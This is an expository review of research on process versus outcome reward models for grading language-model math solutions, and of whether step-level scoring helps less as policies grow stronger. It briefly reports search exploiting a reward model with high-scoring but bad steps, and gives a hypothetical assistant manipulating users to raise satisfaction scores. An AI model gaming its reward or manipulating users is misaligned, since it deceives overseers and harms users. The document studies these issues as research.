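# Whether the advantage of process reward models shrinks as base models get stronger

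## What process reward models do and how their advantage is measured

A process reward model (PRM) is a machine-learning model that scores each step of a solution, usually a language model's solution to a mathematics problem. An outcome reward model (ORM), the older design, gives the whole solution one score and is trained on whole solutions labeled only as right or wrong. Models that score solutions or parts of them are called verifiers, and the language model that writes the solutions is called the policy. Language models make mistakes partway through long chains of reasoning, and one wrong step can make all the later ones wrong, so a verifier that can identify the faulty step is appealing.

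*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes two main uses of these models. At test time, when the policy faces new problems, step scores help rank finished solutions or steer the policy as it writes. In reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model tries things and receives rewards, step scores can serve as the rewards.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) found that a PRM clearly beat an ORM at picking out correct solutions to competition problems from the MATH dataset. But when *Is PRM Necessary?* (Feng, Chen et al., 2025) applied a strong PRM to two reasoning models (models that have learned, through reinforcement learning, to write long and often self-correcting reasoning before they answer), the PRM did no better than a simple vote among the models' own answers. The paper concluded that current PRMs help weaker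 models but not models that already reason well. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (Liu, Gao et al., 2025) also reported limited gains for strong policies. *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision* (Deng, Liu et al., 2026) still calls PRMs an important component of verification, search, self-correction and reinforcement learning, but the policies in its experiments are small models from 2024, such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

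The disputed claim is that the advantage of step-level scoring shrinks as policies get stronger. Whether it does depends a good deal on the baseline it is compared with.

### One solution, scored both ways

Lightman and colleagues give a short solution that illustrates the difference between the two verifiers. In a class of 30, 20 students scored 80 on a test, 8 scored 90 and 2 scored 100, and the task is to find the class average. The scores add up to 2,520, so the average is 84. The policy, a version of GPT-4, correctly wrote the total as 80 × 20 + 90 × 8 + 100 × 2. In its seventh step, it tried to simplify this and got 80 × (20 + 1) + 90 × 8 + 100, which replaces one of the two scores of 100 with a score of 80. The rest of the arithmetic is correct given that error, and it leads to a total of 2,500 and an average of 83.33.

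An ORM is trained on this solution with a single label, "wrong", and has to learn from many such examples what the wrong solutions have in common. Lightman and colleagues call this a credit-assignment problem and think it is worst on hard questions, where nearly every solution contains an error somewhere and another "wrong" label adds little information. Final-answer labels also count a solution as right if it reaches 84 through bad reasoning.

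As a training example for a PRM, the same solution has seven labels, with the first six steps marked right and the seventh wrong. Lightman and colleagues deliberately chose this first-error rule, under which labelling stops at the first mistake. From a right solution, both kinds of verifier learn that every step is fine. From a wrong one, the PRM also learns where the first mistake is. The rule also gives human labellers less to do. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a drawback of the rule, which is that it treats everything after the first wrong step as wrong too and so misjudges a solution that corrects its own mistake.

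Neither verifier has the true answer when it scores a new solution. The ORM returns one score for the whole solution, its estimate of the chance that the solution is right. The PRM returns a score after each step, and on the class-average problem it gave the seventh step a low score.

Lee and colleagues stress that an ORM takes the full chain of reasoning as input and can use any part of it. ORMs and PRMs differ in their labels, and a PRM's step scores also have to be combined afterwards. The same distinction applies to generative verifiers, which write out their own checking before they give a verdict. The score of such a verifier is usually the probability it assigns to "Yes" at the end, divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No", and averaged over several written checks. A generative ORM may check a solution line by line, but Lee and colleagues select its training texts only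 by whether the final verdict agrees with the known outcome. For their generative PRM, the training texts must also match the step labels.

### From step scores to one score

To rank solutions with a PRM, the step scores must be combined into one score per solution. The four common ways are to take the lowest step score, multiply the step scores, average them, or use only the last step's score. Suppose the class-average solution has fourteen steps, and a PRM gives 0.05 to the seventh and 0.98 to each of the others (invented numbers). The minimum is 0.05 and the product is about 0.04, so either method would rank the solution low. The average is 0.91, and the last-step score is 0.98. In practice the last-step score should be lower than in this example if the PRM has learned the first-error rule, because it reads the last step along with all the earlier ones.

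If each score is read as the probability that the step is right, the product is the natural choice because it estimates the chance that every step is right. But the product falls as solutions get longer. Five steps at 0.98 multiply to 0.90, while thirty multiply to only 0.55, even though no step in the longer solution is more doubtful. Lightman and colleagues noted this slight bias against longer solutions.

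The choice of aggregation rule has usually mattered little. Lightman and colleagues tried the product and the minimum, each with two ways of treating steps that labellers had marked "neutral", and the four versions solved between 77.4% and 78.2% of their test problems. Lee and colleagues found only marginal differences among all four rules, with the minimum slightly ahead. The choice mattered more with a weaker PRM, Skywork-PRM-7B. When Liu and colleagues used it to pick the single highest-scoring solution on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, accuracy was 83.0% with the minimum, 84.4% with the last step and 85.8% with the average, all below the 86.8% of a plain vote. With Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the rules gave between 87.4% and 87.8%. Liu and colleagues attribute this difference to cleaner training data, because the makers of the Qwen verifier had used a language model to remove wrong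 steps that were labelled "right". A study that reports one aggregation rule for one weak PRM may therefore understate the accuracy that step scores can achieve by two or three points, which is as large as some of the effects in dispute.

### Choosing among many solutions

The simplest use of a verifier is best-of-N, in which the policy writes N solutions to the same problem and the verifier picks the one it scores highest. Majority voting, also known as self-consistency, takes the most common final answer among the N solutions and needs no verifier. This baseline is hard to beat and requires nothing beyond the samples, but it needs short answers that can match, so it doesn't work for proofs. Liu and colleagues also test a hybrid that adds up the verifier's scores for all solutions sharing an answer and picks the answer with the highest total.

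Guided search uses the verifier while the policy is still writing solutions. In the version of beam search that Liu and colleagues describe, the policy might write 16 possible first steps. The PRM keeps the 4 it scores highest, the policy writes 4 continuations of each, and the cycle repeats until the solutions are finished. A bad score does more damage than in best-of-N because it can cut off a line of reasoning that would have led to a correct answer. But a good PRM can lead the policy to solutions it would rarely have written unaided.

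Best-of-N and majority voting cannot score higher than pass@N, the share of problems for which at least one of the N solutions is correct, because they only select among those solutions. Guided search changes the solutions the policy generates, so it is not limited by the pass@N of ordinary sampling.

### Three measures of the advantage

The literature speaks of PRMs "helping" in at least three senses. All of them hold the policy and N fixed.

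- The gain over majority voting is accuracy with a verifier minus accuracy with majority voting.
- The process-outcome gap is accuracy with a PRM minus accuracy with an ORM.
- The share of errors removed is a gain divided by the error rate of the method it is compared with. Going from 90% to 95% removes half the errors.

These can move in different directions for the same pair of policies. The figures below are invented, but nothing in them is far-fetched.

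| Policy | Majority voting | Best-of-N with ORM | Best-of-N with PRM | Gain of PRM over majority voting | Process-outcome gap | Share of majority voting's errors removed by PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 60% | 66% | 72% | 12 points | 6 points | 30% |
| Stronger | 88% | 86% | 92% | 4 points | 6 points | 33% |

The PRM's gain over majority voting has fallen by two thirds, but the gap between the PRM and the ORM is unchanged, and the share of errors removed has risen slightly. Verifiers of both kinds help less, while step labels have kept their full advantage over outcome labels. A study without an ORM cannot detect this, and several of the studies cited for the shrinking advantage have no ORM. It is not odd for an ORM to do worse than a plain vote. Lee and colleagues saw this on mathematics problems when they built the verifiers on a small model of 1.5 billion parameters, and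 the PRM built on the same model still beat the ORM.

The share of errors removed is also unreliable when few errors remain. If a policy gets 97% of a 500-problem test right, only 15 errors are left, and three lucky picks would remove a fifth of them.

Some published figures instead use the accuracy of a single solution as the baseline. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) defines "verification gain" as the share of correct solutions among those a verifier accepts, minus the share among all solutions. Liu and colleagues report the relative improvement over one solution, which is even harder to compare across policies. A rise from 30% to 60% is a relative gain of 100%, which no policy that starts above 50% can match. A gain over a single solution also includes any improvement that majority voting would have achieved with the same samples.

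### How the policy's success rate sets the room for gain

If a policy solves a problem 5% of the time and its attempts are independent, the chance that all 16 attempts fail is 0.95 to the power 16, or 44%, so pass@16 is 56%. Pass@64 is about 96%, so a perfect verifier would nearly always find a right solution among 64 attempts. Majority voting usually would not, because only about three of the 64 answers are right and some wrong answer is likely to have more votes. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* that with many samples, majority voting settles on the policy's single most probable answer. Even with more samples, it can therefore succeed on this problem only if each wrong answer has a probability below 5%.

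When the policy solves a problem 90% of the time, a verifier can add little to majority voting. The voting theorem in *Odds Law* (2026) shows that for n independent votes and a success rate p above one half, the majority is right with probability at least 1 − exp(−2n(p − ½)²). With p at 0.9 and fifteen votes, this bound is about 99.2%, and the true probability is higher, so even a perfect verifier would improve accuracy by less than one percentage point.

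The class-average problem from earlier belongs to this second sort. Lightman and colleagues' policy solved it 93.5% of the time, so a majority vote would have returned 84 anyway, and the PRM's correct objection to the seventh step did not improve accuracy. They also show a trigonometry problem that the policy solved only 0.1% of the time, or about twice in 1,860 attempts, and the PRM ranked a correct solution first. They chose that example for display, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens, but it shows that a verifier can help when the policy rarely finds the right answer.

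A test mixes problems that the policy solves at different rates, and a stronger policy shifts the mixture toward problems it solves reliably. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a large open model, solved 76.2% of the MATH-500 problems more than 80% of the time, so almost no verifier could improve accuracy much on three quarters of the test. As policies improve, accuracy gains on a fixed test will shrink even if the verifier stays equally good. Harder problems can leave more room for gains, but only up to a point. If the policy solves a problem once in 2,000 attempts, pass@64 is only 3%, so the verifier usually has no correct solution to pick.

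### Two explanations for a small gain

A gain may be small because there is little room for improvement or because the verifier can no longer tell good solutions from bad ones. Zhou and colleagues have the clearest evidence for the second explanation. They had 15 models check one another's work and recorded how often each rejected a wrong solution. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by the small Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak policies contradict themselves and make visible slips, while strong ones tend to make an early mistake, such as a missed case, and then reason consistently from it. The checkers were general language models prompted to write out their verdicts, so the figures may not carry over exactly to PRMs.

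A little arithmetic shows how much such a drop can matter. Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of right solutions, and the policy solves a problem 5% of the time. If the verifier rejects 68% of the wrong solutions, about 13% of those it accepts are right, well over double the starting rate. If it rejects 17%, the figure is 5.4%, and the checking has been close to useless. The room for gain on that problem is the same in both cases. (A verifier with graded scores can do better than one that only accepts or rejects, but it faces the same difficulty.)

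If the gain shrank because the test left little room for improvement, a harder test should bring it back with the same PRM, but a harder test will not help if the verifier is the problem. The verifier may be out of date. Liu and colleagues distinguish PRMs trained on solutions from the policy they now score from PRMs trained on another model's solutions, and they attribute many bad scores to the mismatch between the training solutions and the policy being scored. Most public PRMs were trained on short solutions by older models. A PRM may therefore fail on a new reasoning model because of this mismatch, because of the first-error rule, or because step labels add nothing more. Only the last reason would confirm the strong form of the claim.

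The gap between pass@N and majority voting is a first test of how much room a verifier has to improve on the vote. If the gap is close to zero, a null result is not evidence about the verifier's quality. If it is ten or fifteen points and best-of-N still only matches the vote, the verifier has missed correct answers that were among the samples. The gap somewhat overstates the room for improvement, because pass@N counts correct answers reached by a lucky guess or a faulty argument, which a verifier that checks every step properly should reject.

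## Process and outcome verifiers compared on the same model

Few studies have directly measured the gap between process and outcome verifiers, and their results differ. The gap was under one point in a 2022 study and nearly six points in a 2023 study. In 2025, with better verifiers of both kinds, it averaged about zero. Policies got stronger over those years, but the test problems, the number of step labels and how researchers produced them also changed.

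### Grade-school problems, 2022

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), a DeepMind paper, made the first thorough comparison. It used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers. The policy, a 70-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned on GSM8K's written solutions, produced 96 solutions to each of 1,319 test problems. The verifiers' scores then weighted a vote among the final answers.

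They reported two kinds of error. Final-answer error is the share of problems with a wrong answer. Trace error is the share of correctly answered problems whose solution contains at least one step that human annotators marked as wrong. In one of their examples, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time. The solution contains the line "Tyrion goes out 6 face masks every day" but still ends with the right answer, 12 masks in two days.

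| Selection method | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Each verifier removed roughly a third of majority voting's errors, and the two differed by 0.7 points, or about nine problems. The difference in trace error is no more certain, because annotators often disagreed about what counts as a mistake. If both annotators must object, trace error is 0.6% for the ORM and 0.5% for the PRM. If one objection is enough, the figures are 8.3% and 6.5%.

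The study's main finding, that process feedback gives similar accuracy with fewer reasoning errors, comes more from differences in how the policies were trained than from differences between the verifiers. A policy trained only on whether its final answers were right had a trace error of 19.8%, against 11.4% for the policy trained on written solutions, although their final-answer errors were close (23.5% and 22.3%).

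The ORM was also fairly good at checking steps. Uesato and colleagues had it predict, after every step, whether the final answer would be right. These predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the outcome labels from its own training only 77% of the time. They guess that recognizing a sound step is easier than working out the answer independently. They warn that the result may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step seldom leads to a right answer.

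The design also made a large gap unlikely, because the PRM was the ORM with a little extra training on step labels. The ORM was trained on 96 solutions to each of about 7,100 training problems, while the PRM had only 9,856 human-labelled steps from 1,560 solutions. Because this set was so small, Uesato and colleagues initialized the PRM from the trained ORM and fine-tuned it at a low learning rate.

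### Competition problems, 2023

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI collected about 80 times as many step labels. Their dataset, PRM800K, has 800,000 human labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. To get the most from each label, they mainly showed labellers solutions that reached a wrong answer but scored highly with the current PRM. A fine-tuned GPT-4 generated the solutions, and the test used 500 held-out MATH problems with up to 1,860 solutions to each.

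The PRM solved 78.2% of the problems, the ORM 72.4% and majority voting 69.6%. The PRM's lead over the ORM was 5.8 points, or 29 problems, and it widened as N grew. The PRM made 28% fewer errors than majority voting, and the ORM made 9% fewer.

Lightman and colleagues attribute the gap to credit assignment. If so, it should be widest on hard problems, but their breakdown by difficulty fits that only partly. They sorted the problems into fifths by how often the policy solved them, and the PRM was ahead in every fifth, including the easiest. On the easiest problems, the ORM's accuracy fell slightly as N grew. With enough attempts, even a policy that nearly always succeeds will write a wrong solution that an ORM scores highly, and the PRM was much less prone to this error. More samples helped most on the hardest fifth, where a right solution may turn up only once in hundreds of attempts.

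The result on easy problems bears on policy strength because more problems are easy for a stronger policy. On easy problems, a PRM can keep its lead over an ORM even though it has little room to improve on majority voting.

Lightman and colleagues found a similar pattern on 234 questions from recent American exams that GPT-4 was unlikely to have seen in training. On the 84 questions from the AMC, a high-school mathematics competition, the PRM solved 53.2%, the ORM 49.1% and majority voting 32.8%. The ORM achieved most of the gain over majority voting, and the gap between the two verifiers amounts to three or four questions. The other questions came from Advanced Placement exams in calculus, chemistry and physics, which were easier for the policy, and the ORM did worse than majority voting on all three. In calculus, the PRM scored 86.7%, majority voting 80.0% and the ORM 68.9%. Most of the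 PRM's overall lead over the ORM (72.9% to 63.8%) therefore came from the easier exams.

### The rerun with matched training data

In the main experiment, the ORM and PRM learned from different data. The ORM's training set had 100 randomly sampled solutions per problem and was about ten times the size of PRM800K, while the PRM's consisted mostly of wrong solutions chosen because they looked convincing. The ORM's labels also marked solutions as correct when flawed reasoning happened to reach the right answer. Any of these differences could have widened or narrowed the 5.8-point gap.

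Repeating the work with human labellers would have cost too much, so Lightman and colleagues used their large PRM as the labeller and trained small verifiers on its judgements. The small models had about 200 times less pretraining compute than GPT-4. All the verifiers saw the same solutions and differed only in their labels:

- a PRM learned from a label on every step,
- one ORM learned from a single label per solution, "right" only if the large PRM accepted every step,
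- another ORM learned from whether the final answer was right.

The PRM did best at every amount of training data, from 1 to 200 solutions per problem. The ORM trained on stricter labels clearly beat the one trained on final answers, so some of that ORM's deficit came from flawed solutions that happened to reach the right answer. Lightman and colleagues suspect that such solutions are a bigger problem in MATH than in many other domains. The rerun may slightly favor the PRM because the teacher model was also a PRM, but it rules out unequal data as the only cause of the gap.

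Lightman and colleagues also used the rerun to explain why their result differed from that of Uesato and colleagues. They had used a stronger model, harder problems and far more step labels. They discount the stronger model, because their small models showed the gap too, and put most weight on the labels. In the rerun, a small number of step labels gave about the same accuracy as a large number of outcome labels, which is roughly what Uesato and colleagues had compared. The PRM was more accurate only as step labels became plentiful. This explanation of the 2022 result is convincing, but the rerun used MATH and so could not separate the effect of the number of labels from that of problem difficulty.

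### The negative alignment tax

An alignment tax is the performance a developer gives up by choosing a safer method. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, which announced the 2023 results, described process supervision as having a negative alignment tax, "at least in the math domain". Process supervision directly rewards reasoning that people have approved, which should make a model's reasoning easier to follow, and it also solved more problems than outcome supervision. Developers would then have a commercial reason to choose it.

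The person who shared the announcement on the forum LessWrong, in a post also titled *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, found the arguments for a negative tax compelling but pointed out that the experiments measured only capability. The experiments did not use process supervision to make a model safer, so the link to safety was an analogy.

Uesato and colleagues had already given a reason to doubt that the analogy carries over. In mathematics, bad steps usually lead to wrong answers, so process and outcome feedback favor much the same behavior. In other domains, they can favor different behavior. For example, an assistant might raise its users' reported satisfaction by manipulating them, and a method that penalized the manipulation would score lower on satisfaction. The tax would then be positive in exactly the situation where process supervision is useful for safety.

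Even within mathematics, the claim depends on how large the gap between process and outcome verifiers is. If there is no gap, process supervision still takes more work, because somebody has to label the steps.

### Step labels without human labellers

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) avoided that cost in *Math-Shepherd*. To label a step, they had another language model, the completer, finish the solution from that point eight times. If any of the eight attempts reached the known right answer, the step counted as good. They also tried using the fraction of successful attempts as a graded label, and the resulting verifiers performed about the same. They labelled around 440,000 solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems with this method.

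The automatic labels were reasonably accurate on easy problems. Wang, Li and colleagues labelled 160 GSM8K steps by hand, and the automatic labels matched 86% of them when a 70-billion-parameter completer made four attempts from each step. Accuracy fell with more attempts, because each one is another chance to reach the right answer from a bad step.

They then compared verifiers on several policies, with 256 solutions per problem. The table shows accuracy on the 500 MATH problems that Lightman and colleagues used, and the last column shows the gap between process and outcome verifiers on GSM8K.

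| Policy | Majority voting | ORM | PRM | Gap on MATH | Gap on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-70B | 39.4% | 40.4% | 44.5% | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| LLemma-34B | 44.2% | 43.7% | 46.0% | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| DeepSeek-67B | 45.4% | 45.3% | 47.0% | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 35.1% | 36.4% | 37.3% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Mistral-7B after reinforcement learning | 42.3% | 41.3% | 41.1% | −0.2 | 0.8 |

The gap on MATH shrinks across the three large policies as their voting accuracy rises, which fits the disputed pattern. The evidence is weak, because the three models come from different families and are six points apart in accuracy, and 1.7 points on 500 problems is only eight or nine problems. Mistral-7B, the weakest policy, has a smaller gap than any of them, although its verifiers were also smaller.

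The last row is more informative because the policy improved while the verifiers stayed the same. Wang, Li and colleagues improved Mistral-7B by reinforcement learning with step rewards, and afterwards both verifiers did worse than majority voting on MATH. They think the verifiers were no longer good enough for the stronger policy.

Wang, Li and colleagues conclude that the PRM's advantage over the ORM is greater on MATH than on GSM8K because harder problems take more steps. But whether step labels look more useful on harder problems depends on the measure. For all three large policies, the PRM's advantage is greater on MATH in percentage points but greater on GSM8K as a share of the ORM's remaining errors, because the ORM left few errors on GSM8K. For LLaMA2-70B, the PRM removed 17% of those errors on GSM8K and 7% on MATH.

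Combining the ORM's scores with a vote also closed some of the gap. This hybrid took DeepSeek-67B to 47.0% on MATH, the same as the PRM alone. Combining the PRM's scores with a vote raised its result to 48.1%.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model*, had mixed results with labels of the same general type. With a Mistral policy, accuracy kept rising as N grew for every verifier except the ORM. With a stronger policy, from DeepSeek, the ORM did very well on GSM8K, which they took as a sign that good training data can make an ORM powerful.

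### What the automatic labels measure

A Math-Shepherd label records whether a model can still reach the right answer from a given step. No one checks the step itself, so the labels spread information about outcomes over the steps of a solution. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), of Alibaba's Qwen team, make this criticism in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, after the team tried to build a PRM this way on about 500,000 problems.

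They compared three sources of step labels: continuations, a large language model that judged each step directly, and the human labels of PRM800K. They trained a 7-billion-parameter PRM on each and tested it with best-of-8 on seven mathematics benchmarks, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct as the policy. They also tested it on ProcessBench, where a verifier must find the first wrong step in a solution or recognize that there is none. The ProcessBench score, F1, is high only if the verifier does well on both flawed and correct solutions.

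| Source of step labels | Labelled solutions | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Language-model judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| Human labellers (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The label sources rank in opposite orders on the two tests. Human labels were best for finding mistakes, with less than a third of the data, and their advantage held on olympiad problems much harder than the MATH problems in PRM800K. Wang, Li and colleagues had found that their automatic labels beat PRM800K for choosing solutions, and suggested this was because PRM800K's solutions came from GPT-4 and did not resemble those of their own policies. Their finding probably holds for choosing solutions, but it doesn't show that the automatic labels taught a verifier to check steps.

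The continuation labels contain errors in both directions. A completer can recover from a wrong step and still reach the right answer, or make a mistake after a correct one. Recoveries should become more common as completers get better at correcting themselves, so the labels may get noisier as models improve, at least if one success in eight continuations is enough to label a step correct.

Zhang and colleagues addressed the problem by keeping a solution only when the continuations and the language-model judge agreed on where the first mistake was. This removed about 60% of the data. Filtering raised the PRM's ProcessBench score from 40.1 to 46.3 but hardly changed its best-of-8 accuracy. They used the same filter on a larger dataset to build the PRMs they released.

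### Why best-of-N is a poor test of step checking

None of the three PRMs in the table above beat majority voting, which scored 66.2%. Neither did any of the seven PRMs from other groups that Zhang and colleagues tested, which scored between 61.6% and 64.9%. There was room for improvement, since pass@8 was 74.7%. So by early 2025 most open PRMs did not improve on majority voting, even with a 7-billion-parameter policy, and later null results on strong policies are not necessarily caused by the policy's strength.

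Best-of-N can mislead because it checks only the final answer. Zhang and colleagues had people check the steps in solutions that reached the right answer, all from the 7-billion-parameter policy. The share containing a mistake was 5.1% on GSM8K, 11.9% on MATH, 27.4% on OlympiadBench and 43.4% on Omni-MATH, the hardest of the four. A good step checker gives these flawed solutions low scores and may then pick one with a wrong answer, which best-of-N counts as a failure. A verifier that ignores the bad steps gets credit for the right answer. The penalty for careful checking therefore grows on harder problems, where people hope step labels will help.

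Most PRMs often missed wrong steps in ProcessBench solutions that reached the right answer. The public Math-Shepherd PRM found the mistake 13.9% of the time, and the PRM trained on PRM800K found it 38.2% of the time. The Qwen team's own PRMs reached 53.9% and 58.1%.

Zhang and colleagues also argue that tuning a PRM for best-of-N makes it more like an ORM. Four of the public PRMs gave their lowest score to the last step, which usually states the answer, in more than 40% of solutions. The Qwen team's PRMs did so in about 18%. But the two PRMs with the lowest rates, 9.1% and 9.8%, were among the worst at finding mistakes, so a low rate doesn't prove that a PRM checks the steps.

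Best-of-N remains a reasonable measure for someone who only wants right answers, but a small gain in it is poor evidence about whether a PRM can check reasoning. *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) still describes PRM scores as often noisy and difficult to evaluate.

### Strong verifiers of both kinds

The Qwen team's comparison of its best PRM with its best ORM comes closest to updating the 2023 result. Both models have 72 billion parameters, but they were not trained on the same solutions, so the experiment compares two finished models, as the main experiment of Lightman and colleagues did.

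| Policy | N | Majority voting | ORM | PRM | Process-outcome gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 8 | 66.2% | 68.9% | 69.3% | 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct | 8 | 70.2% | 70.8% | 70.7% | −0.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 64 | 56.3% | 60.5% | 59.2% | −1.3 |

The first two rows average seven benchmarks, and the third averages a different, harder set of six. Zhang and colleagues also tried guided search, in which a different 7-billion-parameter policy wrote eight candidates for each step and the PRM chose the best. This scored 66.6%, against 66.5% for best-of-8 with the ORM. The PRM was much better at locating mistakes on ProcessBench, with an F1 of 78.3 against the ORM's 38.9, but it was no better on average at choosing answers.

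Some results differ widely from the averages, however. In the third row, the PRM scored 87.8% on the same 500 MATH problems that Lightman and colleagues used, the ORM 82.0% and majority voting 84.2%. The process-outcome gap is 5.8 points, the same as in 2023, although this policy's majority vote is almost 15 points more accurate than GPT-4's was. As a share of the ORM's errors, the gap rose from 21% to 32%. The exact match is a coincidence, since the verifiers and N differ between the two studies, but the result is hard to reconcile with the view that the process-outcome gap always shrinks as policies improve. With eight solutions per problem, the ORM had beaten the vote on MATH and nearly matched the PRM (88.5% for the ORM, 88.7% for the PRM), but here it fell below the vote. This looks like the weakness that Lightman and colleagues saw on their easiest problems, where extra samples gave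 the ORM more chances to pick a bad solution.

The PRM scored lower than the ORM overall at N = 64 because of the AIME, a harder competition, where it solved 7 of 30 questions and the ORM solved 11. Without those 30 questions the PRM would lead by about one point, so which verifier leads overall depends on a difference of four questions.

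## Gains across model sizes and problem difficulties

Liu and colleagues tested the disputed claim more directly by keeping the benchmark fixed and changing the policy. They used three Llama models from Meta and seven Qwen2.5 models from Alibaba, which range from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters (0.5B to 72B). The share of MATH-500 problems the Qwen models solve in one attempt rises with size, from 31.6% to 83.8%. Liu and colleagues concluded that extra computation at test time greatly improves weak policies and does little for strong ones. That holds when gains are measured in percentage points, but much less clearly when they are measured as the share of errors removed.

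### Recomputed gains on MATH-500

For each policy, Liu and colleagues give the best accuracy they reached with a PRM. They tried seven PRMs and, in most experiments, budgets of 4 to 256 solutions. Their three methods were best-of-N, beam search, and diverse verifier tree search, which runs several beam searches independently so that the surviving candidates don't all become alike. The accuracies and the relative gains in the table's last column are theirs, and the other two columns are calculated from their figures.

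| Policy | One solution | Majority voting | Best result with a PRM | Gain over majority voting | Share of voting's errors removed | Relative gain over one solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 31.6% | 47.2% | 76.4% | 29.2 | 55% | 141.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 54.4% | 68.4% | 85.6% | 17.2 | 54% | 57.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.0% | 77.0% | 87.6% | 10.6 | 46% | 36.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.8% | 83.6% | 91.0% | 7.4 | 45% | 18.5% |
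| Qwen2.5-14B | 80.2% | 85.6% | 91.0% | 5.4 | 38% | 13.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 82.4% | 87.0% | 90.6% | 3.6 | 28% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 83.8% | 87.2% | 91.8% | 4.6 | 36% | 9.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 26.0% | 39.0% | 66.2% | 27.2 | 45% | 154.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 41.4% | 58.4% | 78.2% | 19.8 | 48% | 88.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.8% | 66.4% | 80.6% | 14.2 | 42% | 61.8% |

Between the smallest and largest Qwen policies, the gain over majority voting falls by a factor of six, from 29.2 points to 4.6, but the share of errors removed falls only from 55% to 36%. Voting left the 0.5B policy with 264 wrong answers out of 500, and the PRM methods reduced that by 146. It left the 72B policy with 64 wrong answers, and the PRM methods reduced that by 23. Among the Llama models, the gain in points halves between 1B and 8B, while the share of errors removed stays between 42% and 48%.

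The relative gain over a single solution falls by a factor of 15, but this figure exaggerates the contrast. For the 0.5B policy, voting alone accounts for 15.6 points of the PRM result's 44.8-point gain over a single solution.

Someone deciding whether to use a PRM cares mostly about the gain in points, and 4.6 points may not justify scoring hundreds of solutions. But the share of errors removed is more informative about whether a PRM can still recognize a strong policy's good solutions, and that share declines slowly.

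These shares are rough. The 32B policy has the lowest at 28%, but solving five more problems would have put it level with the 72B policy. Liu and colleagues also give two results for the 1.5B policy, 85.6% in one comparison and 81.8% in another. With the lower result, the 1.5B policy's share of errors removed drops from 54% to 42%.

They don't describe using separate problems to choose the PRM and the method, so each PRM result appears to be the best of several on the same 500 problems. Majority voting had no such selection, so the comparison favors PRMs for all ten policies, but this matters most where the whole gain is about 20 problems.

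With a PRM, the four largest Qwen policies all score between 90.6% and 91.8%, a spread of six problems. Higher scores are possible on this test, since DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoning model, solved 97.3% in a single attempt, including at least 27 of the 41 problems that the 72B policy still missed. The limit is either in the solutions these policies write or in the PRM's ability to recognize the correct ones, and pass@N would distinguish between the two.

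### Where step scores help

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) had already found, in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, that the benefit of a PRM depends heavily on the problem. They tested a single policy, a version of Google's PaLM 2, on the same 500 MATH problems. They sampled 2,048 solutions to each problem and sorted the problems into fifths by how often the policy succeeded. Within each fifth, they compared best-of-N with beam search guided by the same PRM, at budgets of 4, 16, 64 and 256 solutions.

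On the easiest two fifths of problems, beam search got worse as the budget grew, while best-of-N did not. Snell and colleagues attribute this to exploitation of the PRM, where search finds steps that score well but aren't good. Some of the resulting solutions ended in repetitive steps that added nothing, and others were only one or two steps long. On the third and fourth fifths, beam search consistently beat best-of-N. The policy seldom solved these problems on its own, so steering it made more difference. On the hardest fifth, no method made much progress at any budget.

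They also compared the small policy, given extra computation at test time, with a model about 14 times larger that generated a single solution. Total computation, including pretraining, was the same for both. The small policy generally won on easy and medium problems, and the larger model usually won on the hardest ones. The larger model's advantage also grew when the models had to generate a lot of text relative to the amount they were pretrained on.

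Sorting problems into fifths by difficulty works for one policy but is misleading across several, because a strong policy's hardest fifth may contain problems it usually solves. Liu and colleagues therefore used fixed thresholds. A problem is easy if a single attempt succeeds at least half the time, medium if it succeeds 10% to 50% of the time, and hard below that. The best method in each group depended on the policy's size.

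| Policy size | Easy problems | Medium problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 7B | Best-of-N | Beam search | Beam search |
| 7B to 32B | Diverse verifier tree search | Diverse verifier tree search | Beam search |
| 72B | Best-of-N | Best-of-N | Best-of-N |

For small policies, search helps on the harder problems, as Snell and colleagues also found. At 72B it no longer helps at any difficulty. Liu and colleagues attribute this to larger models reasoning well enough without a verifier choosing each step. The evidence at 72B is limited for the harder groups, because this policy reliably solves about three quarters of the test, which leaves at most 119 problems in the medium and hard groups combined.

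As policies grow, step scores therefore stop being useful for guiding generation. With the 72B policy, the PRM helps only by ranking finished solutions, which an ORM can also do. The study did not test an ORM, so it does not show how much of the remaining 4.6-point gain depends on step labels.

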